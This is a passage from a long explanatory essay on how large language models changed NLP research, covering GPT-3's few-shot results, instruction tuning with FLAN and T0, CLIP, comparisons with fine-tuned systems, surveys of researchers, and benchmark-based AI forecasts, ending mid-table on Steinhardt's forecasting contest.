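Translation improved greatly. With 64 example pairs, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French to English and 32.6 from English to French. Besides making the model larger, Brown and colleagues stopped filtering out languages other than English, which made up 7% of GPT-3's training text by word count.

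### Learning a task or recognising it

A model given a few-shot prompt may learn a new task from the examples or recognize one it learned in pretraining. Its ability to translate must come mostly from pretraining, since 64 sentences are too few to learn French from. To test whether a model can also learn from the prompt, Brown and colleagues made up tasks that were unlikely to appear on the web. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time zero-shot, 45% with one example and 67% with many. They take this as a sign that the model learns such tasks from the prompt, though they could not confirm that its training text had nothing similar.

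Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In the few-shot test, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only about half the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised more than a few of the answers in that form. Some of its mistakes, such as not carrying a 1, also suggest that it was calculating.

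"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports a broader check for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data. The researchers had meant to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored GPT-3 on only the test items that shared no run of 13 words with the training text. Scores on most benchmarks hardly changed. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell by about three points, and the researchers marked those results with an asterisk. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, but GPT-3's score on the clean items was within half a percent of the original, so its large gain on that benchmark probably isn't due to memorisation.

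### Near chance, and a disappointed reader

On WiC, GPT-3's few-shot score was 49.4%, about what guessing would give, and none of the rewordings that Brown and colleagues tried gave good results. On ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, all the smaller models also scored at chance, about 33%. On the last of ANLI's three rounds, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. When asked to reverse the letters of a word, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

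WiC and ANLI both involve comparing two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was at a disadvantage on such tasks because, unlike BERT, it processes text only from left to right.

Results like these did not impress some early readers. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had been an enthusiastic GPT-2 user, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In his view, the surprise had come with GPT-2, when researchers discovered that a much larger model of the same type could do things nobody had trained it for. By 2020 this was widely known, and several groups were building larger models. He had liked GPT-2's benchmark results as a playful demonstration of how well it handled language, but did not see why anyone should now care about the scores for their own sake, especially as GPT-3's SuperGLUE score was mediocre.

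He also doubted that few-shot prompting involved much learning. On SuperGLUE, the first example helped and the next 31 added little. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in the prompt. He argued that anyone who can add knows what the plus sign means long before the fiftieth sum, so the purpose of the later ones was unclear. The experiment he found most remarkable tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words such as "farduddle" correctly in a sentence. GPT-3 did so, but the experiment consisted of six attempts and had no proper score.

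Commenters replied that GPT-2's creators had in effect predicted that more scale would bring more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed this. One accused nostalgebraist of confusing how useful a result is with how informative it is. He answered that on many individual tasks, the few-shot curves were flattening out before 175 billion parameters or were too noisy to show a trend.

He was largely right about SuperGLUE, where much of the first example's benefit may come from showing the answer format. The word puzzles are evidence against his view, because the score kept climbing well after the first example. His practical objection was that, in his experience, spending a few days labelling data for the exact problem worked better than anything he could do without it. That was a sensible rule for someone with one problem to solve, but it is less persuasive for someone with fifty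 problems, or one that will be different next week.

Others were far more impressed. The essay *scaling hypothesis* (2020), published on gwern.net, urged people to read samples of GPT-3's writing because graphs of benchmark scores give a poor sense of what working with it is like. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling.

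### Tuning on instructions, testing on another kind of task

GPT-3 usually needed examples in the prompt to do well. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggested that one reason was that an instruction without examples often looks unlike anything in the pretraining text. For example, web pages rarely contain a sentence followed by the question "Does this follow from the paragraph above?" and a one-word answer.

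Their remedy was instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow instructions for other tasks too. They started with a 137-billion-parameter Google language model and 62 existing datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task differently. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment instead of the sentiment of a given review. They called the tuned model FLAN.

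A fair test needs tasks that the model did not meet during tuning, and leaving out a single dataset is a weak safeguard, because a model tuned on one set of film reviews has already practised for another. Wei, Bosma and colleagues therefore sorted the 62 datasets into 12 groups by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. To test FLAN on a group, they left the whole group out of the tuning data. For example:

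1. They want to test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.
2. They remove every inference dataset from the tuning mixture. They also remove the paraphrase datasets, since judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar.
3. They tune the pretrained model on everything that is left.
4. They test the result on the inference datasets, using instructions alone.

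To test another group of tasks, the researchers started again from the pretrained model and left that group out of the tuning instead. The "FLAN" results therefore come from several models, each tuned without the type of task it was tested on. The tasks were unseen during tuning, but the web pages used for pretraining may well have contained similar exercises.

FLAN, given only instructions, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat few-shot GPT-3, which had examples in its prompt. These counts use the template that scored best on the development set for each dataset, so they relied partly on labelled data, as did some of GPT-3's scores. On translation, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 in all six directions tested but mostly lost to few-shot GPT-3.

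FLAN's zero-shot score on ANLI was far above GPT-3's few-shot score. Like GPT-3, FLAN processes text from left to right, and it has fewer parameters, so left-to-right processing can't fully explain GPT-3's trouble with comparing sentences. Some of the weakness must have come from pretraining or from how Brown and colleagues phrased the task, so a near-chance score in 2020 was not good evidence that left-to-right models lacked the ability.

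Wei and colleagues also varied the recipe to see what mattered:

- **Number of groups.** Scores on unseen types of task generally rose as they added groups to the tuning data, and had not levelled off at seven. Sentiment analysis was an exception and added almost nothing.
- **Wording.** Tuning on the same data without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset in front of each input, worked much worse. Practice on many tasks was not enough on its own.
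- **Size.** Tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer on unseen types of task. One possible explanation is that the tuning tasks used up the capacity of the smaller models.

Instruction tuning helped little when the task already resembled ordinary text prediction. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, most of which require the model to finish a sentence.

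A month later, BigScience, an open research collaboration, published a similar model called T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). BigScience also rewrote labelled datasets as prompts, with several wordings for each, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture. On tasks that were new to it, T0 often did better than models up to 16 times its size, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), and on part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, it beat models up to six times its size. BigScience found it important to include many different prompts.

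The T0 paper describes the method as an alternative to unsupervised pretraining. This is a slight overstatement, because T0 itself started from a pretrained model. More accurately, instruction tuning made up for much of a smaller model's disadvantage in size. It also brought back labelled datasets, which GPT-2's creators had hoped to avoid. Two years after GPT-2, the best zero-shot results depended on dozens of these datasets, mostly left over from the single-task period, but nobody needed to label examples of the new task.

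### Any list of labels for a picture

CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, did for image classification roughly what prompting did for text. It can classify images without the step that BERT's sentiment classifier needed, in which researchers used labelled examples to learn a row of weights for each label.

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. During training, researchers adjust both so that the lists for a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, while the lists for mismatched pairs point in different ones. The score for a label is then

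*s*(label) = *f*(picture) · *g*(text containing the label)

where *f* and *g* are the two networks and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The text network thus produces the row of weights straight from the label's name.

In a toy version with two numbers per list, suppose a picture gives (0.8, 0.6), "a photo of a dog" gives (0.6, 0.8), "a photo of a cat" gives (1, 0) and "a photo of a bus" gives (0, 1). The scores are 0.96 for the dog, 0.8 for the cat and 0.6 for the bus, so the answer is "dog". To add wolves to the possible answers, someone types "a photo of a wolf" and the text network computes its numbers. Adding wolves to an older kind of classifier required collecting pictures of wolves and training again.

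Radford, Kim and colleagues also trained a model to predict the captions themselves, but CLIP learned to classify unfamiliar datasets much more efficiently. They found that CLIP could compete with earlier models trained for a specific task and was much more robust than conventional models with the same accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. A model trained on one dataset can score well partly by learning that dataset's quirks. CLIP had less opportunity to do this, so the researchers consider zero-shot tests more representative of a model's ability.

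### Where fine-tuned models still led

On some language tasks the gap between prompting and fine-tuning remained huge. These are few-shot results for GPT-3, next to the best fine-tuned results that Brown and colleagues could find in 2020:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Conversational questions about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage, some without an answer | 69.8 | 93.0 |
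| ARC (Challenge) | Hard school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE (high school) | English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Reading that requires counting or arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

FLAN did much better than GPT-3 on the science questions, so part of this gap had closed by late 2021. The table also compares methods more than models, because Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3 and the best scores came from other systems, some with extra parts built for the task. Brown and colleagues also argued that fine-tuned scores can exaggerate how well a model does the underlying task, for the same reason that conventional image classifiers do better on their own dataset than on others. But it would be hard to explain a gap of more than 50 points on DROP this way.

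By mid-2022, someone with a single model could attempt almost any task they could put into writing, including tasks with no labelled data. For a defined task with thousands of labelled examples, fine-tuning was often still better and usually cheaper to run, since full-size GPT-3 was expensive and awkward to use.

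## 2020 to 2026: how far research practice changed

Irpan's recollection implies that once one model could attempt many tasks, researchers mostly stopped training a separate model for each, though they could have continued. Other researchers' accounts largely agree, and counts of published papers show a large change in what the field studies. Direct comparisons of prompted and specialised systems give more mixed results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language research, so it is a weaker guide to robotics, the field Irpan knew best.

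### What language researchers remember

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for a 2025 oral history, from doctoral students to professors and company founders. One of them, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, had early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. It seemed to him that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He sometimes describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis".

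GPT-3's benchmark scores hardly support this, since fine-tuned models still scored far higher on many classic tasks. Callison-Burch was probably reacting to how little work each task now took, which benchmark scores do not measure.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, often checked the results that teams submitted to benchmark leaderboards. He noticed that more and more of them came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. His observation is better evidence than a memory of being amazed, because he saw every entry, not just the ones that impressed him.

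Researchers' memories of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, are more dramatic. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that researchers often lose a single project to a competitor, but with ChatGPT they lost entire types of research. Nazneen Rajani recalls her manager at Hugging Face telling her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that the rest would either pretrain models or turn pretrained ones into systems like ChatGPT. Until then, she says, everyone had basically chosen their own research.

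Journalists picked these 19 people and arranged their words into a story in which ChatGPT suddenly upended the field. A researcher whose work carried on much as before would have had little to add to that story. Several of the 19 have moved to AI companies or founded their own, and all of them already knew how things had turned out.

Gururaja and colleagues, whose interviewees described the rise of benchmarks, worked more systematically. They recruited 26 researchers through recommendations, aiming for a mix of career stages, research areas and types of employer. They asked each one to compare the field at the start of their career with the field now, then labelled passages in the transcripts by theme. The interviews happened to begin in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and ran until May 2023. Hindsight could therefore affect the answers less than in Quanta's interviews, but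 the conversations took place at the height of the excitement. Participants needed at least three publications, which excluded most newcomers and anyone who had given up early. Most worked at North American institutions.

Many of these researchers saw the change as part of a recurring cycle. After an important paper, they said, people rush to apply its method to one task after another. Once the easy results run out, researchers examine the method's flaws and look for alternatives, until another breakthrough restarts the process. Most participants put current work on prompting in the early, easy part of the cycle, and one called it "ChatGPT for X". They disagreed about scale, with some seeing larger models as a reliable method that took little thought, and a minority saying that training them was hard and produced surprising results.

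Several participants thought this cycle had concentrated the field on fewer methods than earlier cycles had. They attributed some of that to convenience, since researchers naturally prefer methods that are easy to run. According to one account, shared software and ready-made models had cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks.

Some participants also spoke of "solving" language processing, and one said classification was solved in 2020. When the interviewers asked what this meant, most became more cautious and said that solving a dataset rarely or never solves the problem behind it. Beltagy's remark about problems disappearing probably needs the same qualification.

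### New habits, few convictions

In *A New Alchemy* (2023), Colin Raffel, who had helped create T5, tried to write down the assumptions behind the new style of research. He proposed that "language model development" had become a field of its own, in which researchers take four things more or less for granted:

- The design of the network, the training procedure and the training objective are basically fixed.
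- A model should be able to do almost any task without further training, and researchers should generally avoid fine-tuning it for a particular one.
- The computing cost of getting a model to do a task is mostly irrelevant, or better hardware will take care of it.
- More computing power in training gives better results.

Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, had previously put much of their effort into designing networks to suit particular problems. They now worked on wording prompts, making models cheaper to run, getting them to follow instructions safely, and connecting them to other software.

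Raffel's second assumption is very close to Irpan's description, and Raffel did not much like it. He admitted to cringing when he saw a technique use a lot of computation to avoid updating a model's parameters. He had co-written a paper arguing that fine-tuning a specialised model took less computation and worked better than putting solved examples in a prompt, but people kept prompting. His list is more credible than an enthusiast's would be because he had argued against the habit he was describing.

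He also gives limited access to the models as a reason for the habit. Many of the best models were available only through their owners' online services, so researchers outside those companies often couldn't change the parameters. Some of the move away from fine-tuning may therefore have had little to do with accuracy.

A survey from the previous year also suggests that researchers changed their methods without being fully convinced. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May to June 2022 that asked people in the field whether they agreed with various disputed statements, and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree. One statement was that larger versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing.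 Only 17% agreed, but respondents had expected 47% to agree on average. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and expected agreement.

Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar. And 61% agreed that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from recent decades of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that description.

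A single important exception would make the statement about scale false, so someone could reject it and still expect larger models to take over most of the field. Indeed, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a term the survey left undefined.

The sample was also small and uneven. The results cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of the researchers who met that condition. Americans were 58% of the sample but about 35% of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Those biases could shift the 17% by a fair amount, but probably not enough to make it a majority. This fits the interviews by Gururaja and colleagues, in which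 many researchers said that others valued scale but few valued it highly themselves as a research contribution.

### What the papers were about

Gururaja and colleagues counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, and found that 46.7% of the papers from 2021 cited BERT. No other work had ever exceeded 27% in a single year. The field had therefore gathered around one pretrained model before prompting became common, although BERT still needed fine-tuning for each task.

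Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched the text of 7,650 papers from ten major conferences. At the ACL's annual conference in 2020, 35% of papers contained the phrase "language model" or a common abbreviation for it. At EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences, the figure was 84% in December 2023. This is easy to misread as the rise of prompting, but a paper that fine-tunes BERT also mentions language models. The names of particular models are more informative. These are the shares of all model names in EMNLP papers, with each family including models built on the original:

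| Family | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 25% |
| Recurrent networks (an older design) | 20% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks (an older design) | 6% | 1% |
| GPT | 5% | 30% |

Zhu and Rzeszotarski also checked whether the term had become more frequent only because more people were writing about language models. If so, its average frequency across all papers would have grown in proportion to the share of papers that used it, as it did until 2022. By the end of 2023, the average was 168% higher than proportional growth would have made it, while authors named specific models no more often than before. They had begun to write about language models in general, even though in 70% of papers most of the model names still came from a single family.

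A paper about reasoning in large models might mention parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, only as motivation, but a word count would treat it like a paper that presents a new parser. To avoid this, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Inspector*, tried to count only what papers contribute. They sampled 748 EMNLP papers from each year between 2020 and 2025. A language model extracted separate claims about each paper's contributions from its abstract, leaving out background. Software then grouped similar claims into 80 topics. For each year, they calculated the share of papers with at least one claim in each topic, so a paper with ten claims about parsing counted once.

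Parsing fell from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 0.1% in 2025, or from about 38 papers in this sample to one. Machine translation, dialogue and question answering each lost between 3.7 and 4.4 percentage points. The share of papers that combine language with images or video roughly tripled, and work on agents (systems that carry out a series of actions) grew tenfold.

People still want translations and answers to questions, so a lack of demand can't explain those declines. Parsing is a little different because it was often a step towards another task, which a general model can attempt directly. Karimov and colleagues warn that a decline in standalone contributions does not mean parsing is solved or worthless. Some work also became harder to classify. The share of claims that fitted none of the 80 topics reached 42% in 2025, and the remaining claims about parsing were mostly scattered among these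 unclassified claims and neighbouring topics.

Several checks supported the main results. Three of the researchers judged a sample of 136 extracted claims, and each rated at least 90% of them good. When the team repeated the extraction with a different language model, all 15 headline trends kept the same direction. But abstracts leave out much of what is in a paper, the people who checked the claims had designed the system, and the detailed validation covers only one conference.

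A topic can also lose share without losing any papers. At the ACL conference, papers about large language models rose from very few before 2022 to roughly 445 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). The number of papers on the many smaller, task-specific topics stagnated while the conference grew. This suggests that much of the older work continued alongside the new. Parsing at EMNLP is an exception, because the number of papers fell as well as their share. For the number to stay constant while the share fell this far, the conference would have had to grow nearly fortyfold, but it grew by only 40% between 2020 and 2023, according to Zhu and Rzeszotarski's totals.

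Counts at language conferences also miss papers that researchers now send elsewhere. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) follows active language researchers and finds that about 80% of their papers appeared at the ACL's conferences until 2020, but only 63% did in 2025. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. This fits the idea that language processing has become less of a separate subject, with its own methods for its own tasks. If the papers that moved were mostly about large models, a count at EMNLP or the ACL conference may understate the change in research practice.

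*LLLMs* (2025) used a language model to classify papers by subject. More than 75% of ACL papers were related to large language models by late 2024, as were about 80% of papers in the language section of a major preprint archive by early 2025. Among the ACL papers on large models, the share concerned with their limitations rose to nearly 38% in 2024, then settled at around 35%. This roughly fits the cycle the interviewees described, in which criticism becomes more common after the initial rush.

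These studies leave little doubt that the subject matter of language research changed, but they provide less evidence about its methods. None of them counts papers that train on five tasks and test on a sixth, and a paper about a large language model may well fine-tune it. Karimov and colleagues identified tuning and running large models as one of the growing topics.

### Prompted models against specialised ones

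A change in what researchers write about could be a fashion. It would be better founded if general models also beat the systems that researchers had built for particular tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper better known for its argument about sudden abilities, collected some early cases. In each of them, a large model with a few solved examples in its prompt set a new best score, ahead of models that researchers had fine-tuned for the task:

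| Model | Benchmarks on which it set a new best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | TriviaQA and PIQA, two sets of questions |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | Three sets of arithmetic problems |
| Flamingo (DeepMind, 2022) | Six sets of questions about pictures or video |

Wei and colleagues present these results as the cause of a social change, the field's turn towards general-purpose models. The list is one-sided as evidence about the models because it contains only wins, and GPT-3 lost many more of these contests than it won. PIQA was also one of the results that Brown and colleagues marked with an asterisk because of overlap with the training data.

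GPT-3 had scored at chance on WiC, a test of word meaning. PaLM also processes text from left to right, and its largest version scored clearly above chance. A design that had looked unsuitable for the task turned out to need more scale, which weakened the case for building a specialized one.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did better against specialised systems than GPT-3 had. OpenAI reported that it beat the best earlier systems, including those tuned to a particular benchmark, on six of seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system. The exception was DROP, the reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, on which GPT-4 scored 80.9 and the specialised system 88.4. GPT-3 had been more than 50 points behind on that test.

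Rogers and Luccioni (2024) object in *Position* that OpenAI gave no detail on how it had selected models and benchmarks, so nobody outside the company could verify the comparison. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's training data secret, which made it impossible to rule out contamination. Their broader complaint is about what "state of the art" had come to mean. A model trained on a task should normally beat the same model without that training, but papers introducing new language models often report only zero-shot or few-shot scores, which gives the impression that no other kind of result matters. A new record among prompted models may therefore be well below the best achievable score.

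This is a fair criticism of the word "best", and it applies to much of what companies publish. It is a weaker objection to the claim that general models caught up. GPT-4 could make an older fine-tuned system unattractive without beating a fine-tuned copy of itself, and few teams could have fine-tuned a model of its size.

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a later comparison, on problems that were new when the systems attempted them. It sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some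 problems, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI language model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit.

Six problems a year are a small sample, and the two sets differed in difficulty. The distinction between specialized and general systems is also not sharp. Google had given its version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, access to a collection of good solutions, and some general advice on olympiad problems, while the 2024 systems relied partly on Gemini models. Still, within a year a version of a general-purpose model had outperformed systems designed for this kind of mathematics, and people no longer had to translate the problems for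 it.

### Where training for the task still pays

*Catwalk* (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a tool for testing many models on many datasets, a year after ChatGPT's release, and demonstrated it by comparing 30 widely used models on 17 datasets. The fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot models by a wide margin on every dataset, although the largest zero-shot model was about ten times the size of the largest fine-tuned one. On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the zero-shot models barely did better than guessing.

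The researchers measured each model's improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the accuracy of guessing. On average, this improvement was 62% greater for the best fine-tuned models than for the zero-shot ones. For example, if guessing scores 50% on a task and a zero-shot model scores 65%, the zero-shot model's improvement is 30%. An improvement 62% greater would be about 49%, or a score of 74%.

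Iz Beltagy, who remembers many problems disappearing in a day, co-wrote *Catwalk*. His memory and the paper's result can both be true, because *Catwalk* ran models that anyone could download, such as GPT-2 and its successors from other groups, and did not include ChatGPT or GPT-4. The result is therefore out of date for the strongest models, but it does show that a hospital or small company that had to run its own model in 2023 had good reason to label some data and fine-tune.

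Rogers and Luccioni add cases in which the form of the task matters. Named-entity recognition requires a program to mark every name of a person, place or organisation in a text, which is awkward to express as a continuation of a prompt. Researchers working on this task, and others working on extracting relations between the things named, reported that few-shot prompting generally did worse than models trained on labelled examples. Both groups closed the gap by adding a trained component to the prompted model.

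Older models have also survived in research that uses language models as tools rather than studying them. Zhu and Rzeszotarski ranked papers by how often they used the term "language model". Between 2020 and 2023, the BERT family's share of model names fell from 56% to 19% in the quarter of papers that used the term most. In the quarter that used it least, BERT's share stayed above 40% and rose slightly. Karimov and colleagues, whose data run to 2025, found that the remaining papers about BERT concentrate on biomedical text and checking factual claims. Continued use is not evidence of accuracy, since people may keep an old model because it is cheap, private or already installed.

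In *Drift Inspector* (2026), Karimov and colleagues used a large general model to read the abstracts but grouped the resulting claims with SPECTER2, a small model pretrained on scientific papers and the citations between them. Its groups matched a hand-made classification of the field slightly better than those of a small general-purpose model (0.689 against 0.681). Grouping the claims took a few minutes on ordinary hardware, and everything after the reading step cost about a hundredth as much as the reading. A small model can be the sensible choice for repeating one narrow operation on thousands of texts, even if a large one could do it too.

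Some specialised systems have no general competitor. Biologists predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, a network that Google DeepMind designed for that purpose and trained on known structures. Most of what it learned is not in written text, and it outputs coordinates for a protein's atoms. A general model can help a biologist run AlphaFold, but this does not replace AlphaFold itself.

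Robotics has partly made the same shift. Wei and colleagues noted that by 2022, researchers were prompting language models to turn instructions, such as a request to tidy up, into lists of actions for a robot. RT-2, the 2023 system that Irpan worked on, went further by starting from a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web, though its creators still had to fine-tune it on demonstrations with real robots. It could then follow instructions about objects absent from the demonstrations, but it learned no new physical movements from the web, so its motor skills were still limited by the robot data.

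Video models are now roughly where GPT-3 was. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave the video-generation model Veo 3 written instructions for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as outlining the objects in a picture or finding a way through a maze. It managed many of them to some degree, though specialised systems were generally more accurate.

### Was it a paradigm shift?

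Historians of science use "paradigm shift" to mean a change in a field's basic assumptions and questions. Quanta asked its interviewees whether large language models had caused one, and their answers differed mostly because they meant different things by the term.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, sees a paradigm shift when researchers stop asking questions they used to think important. He once worked a great deal on sentiment classification, but he says the entire field now focuses on generating language and the old central questions have become peripheral. The counts support his main point, most clearly for parsing, though "entire" is an exaggeration.

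Tal Linzen of New York University emphasises how people use the models. Five or ten years earlier, he would never have expected a language model to follow a typed instruction. Researchers can now do nearly everything through a single interface.

Anna Rogers argues that the principle is not new, because the field has relied on transfer learning from large amounts of text since at least 2013, when researchers began to reuse lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. She and Luccioni define large language models partly by their use in transfer learning, and they count both fine-tuning and prompting as transfer learning, so their definition covers both BERT and GPT-4.

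In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) date the first era of large language models to 2005, when translation systems began to use enormous tables of how often short word sequences occur. They compare the current crisis to that period and expect the resource gap between large companies and everyone else to be temporary again. They also argue that data shortages still hold back many applications and that realistic evaluation is still an open problem.

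McCoy counts it as a big shift that linguists can now test ideas that used to be matters of philosophical debate. But ten years ago, a typical researcher would make a dataset, try a neural network on it and see what happened, and he thinks many still do this with much larger datasets and networks. His description fits much of the work on prompting, in which researchers write a new set of questions and report how several models score.

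Rogers is right about the underlying idea, but her definition leaves out a difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Someone has to choose a task before fine-tuning a model for it, while a prompted model can improve at a task that none of its developers had in mind. This is what surprised Linzen.

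## 2016 to 2024: forecasts made benchmark by benchmark

When researchers trained a separate model for each task, it made sense to forecast each task separately. Forecasters listed tasks AI could not yet do and asked experts when it would do each one, or they extrapolated past scores on a benchmark. Progress in translation came mostly from people working on translation, so it was weak evidence about when a robot would drive a truck.

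General models undermine this assumption. If the same model translates, answers exam questions and writes code, a better version can raise all three scores on the same day. Someone who forecasts the three separately will tend to be wrong about all of them in the same direction, so forecasting many tasks protects less against a large error than it seems to.

### Dates for single tasks

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers in this way several times. In the 2016 survey, led by Katja Grace, researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at various activities. Some of the combined answers were:

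| Activity | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

In 2023 the blog Planned Obsolescence compared the survey's milestones with what had happened since. It judged the 2016 respondents reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. But robotics and game-playing had advanced more slowly than they expected, and language, including programming, had advanced faster.

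The researchers who answered in mid-2022 did worse. They expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, or to beat experts at answering open-ended factual questions whose answers were easy to look up online. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. GPT-3 had been available for two years when the researchers answered, so they knew about general language models and still underestimated the next ones.

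People can reasonably disagree about when a milestone has been reached, because they differ on things like what counts as a good essay. Such disagreement could shift a date by a year or two, but it is unlikely to explain why language tasks came early and robotics tasks late.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, after GPT-4's release. The combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners could not distinguish from a popular musician's new one. By 2026, coding agents were already doing work much like the first two tasks, so those two forecasts were probably somewhat slow again.

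### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what kind of system would do these tasks in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected companies to keep automating research and development, including the development of AI itself. This would produce a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One service would create new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything people wanted at a superhuman level, without any single system being able to do everything.

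Drexler was extrapolating from the research practice of his time. Researchers still fine-tuned a separate model for each task, and he pictured people and software getting much faster at producing these models.

Drexler's forecast of the form AI would take missed the most important development of the next few years. Training one general model and then giving it instructions turned out to be the cheapest way to get a translation service or a coding service. Drexler placed generality in the process that develops new services, but a general model can often provide a new service from a prompt, without any further development.

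Other parts of Drexler's picture held up better. Companies sell general models as services, usually for one bounded request at a time, and connect these models to search engines and other specialised programs. AlphaFold is still a separate system. Drexler's main argument was that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. The shift to general models does not settle that argument, because a model that can attempt many tasks is not necessarily such an agent.

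### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest whose results are unusually easy to check. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's group paid for the forecasts, which between 60 and 70 people made through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Forecasters had to assign probabilities across the full range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check how confident they were as well as how close they came.

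The benchmarks were:

- MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The solver has to produce an answer, with no options to choose from. Computer-science students scored between 40% and 90%.
- MMLU, the exam questions on which GPT-4 later did so well. Guessing among the options scores about 25%, and GPT-3 scored 44%.
- Something Something v2, a set of short videos in which a program must recognise what is happening.
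- Adversarial CIFAR-10, in which someone alters small pictures slightly in order to fool the classifier.

MATH looked especially hard. At least one person told Steinhardt's group, which created the benchmark, that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models. The best score at its release was 6.9%. Planned Obsolescence recounts that the group found scores were rising very slowly as models got larger and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

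The typical forecast for MATH was 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters were so optimistic. He wasn't sure that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | System behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Minerva, a general Google model with further training on mathematical text |
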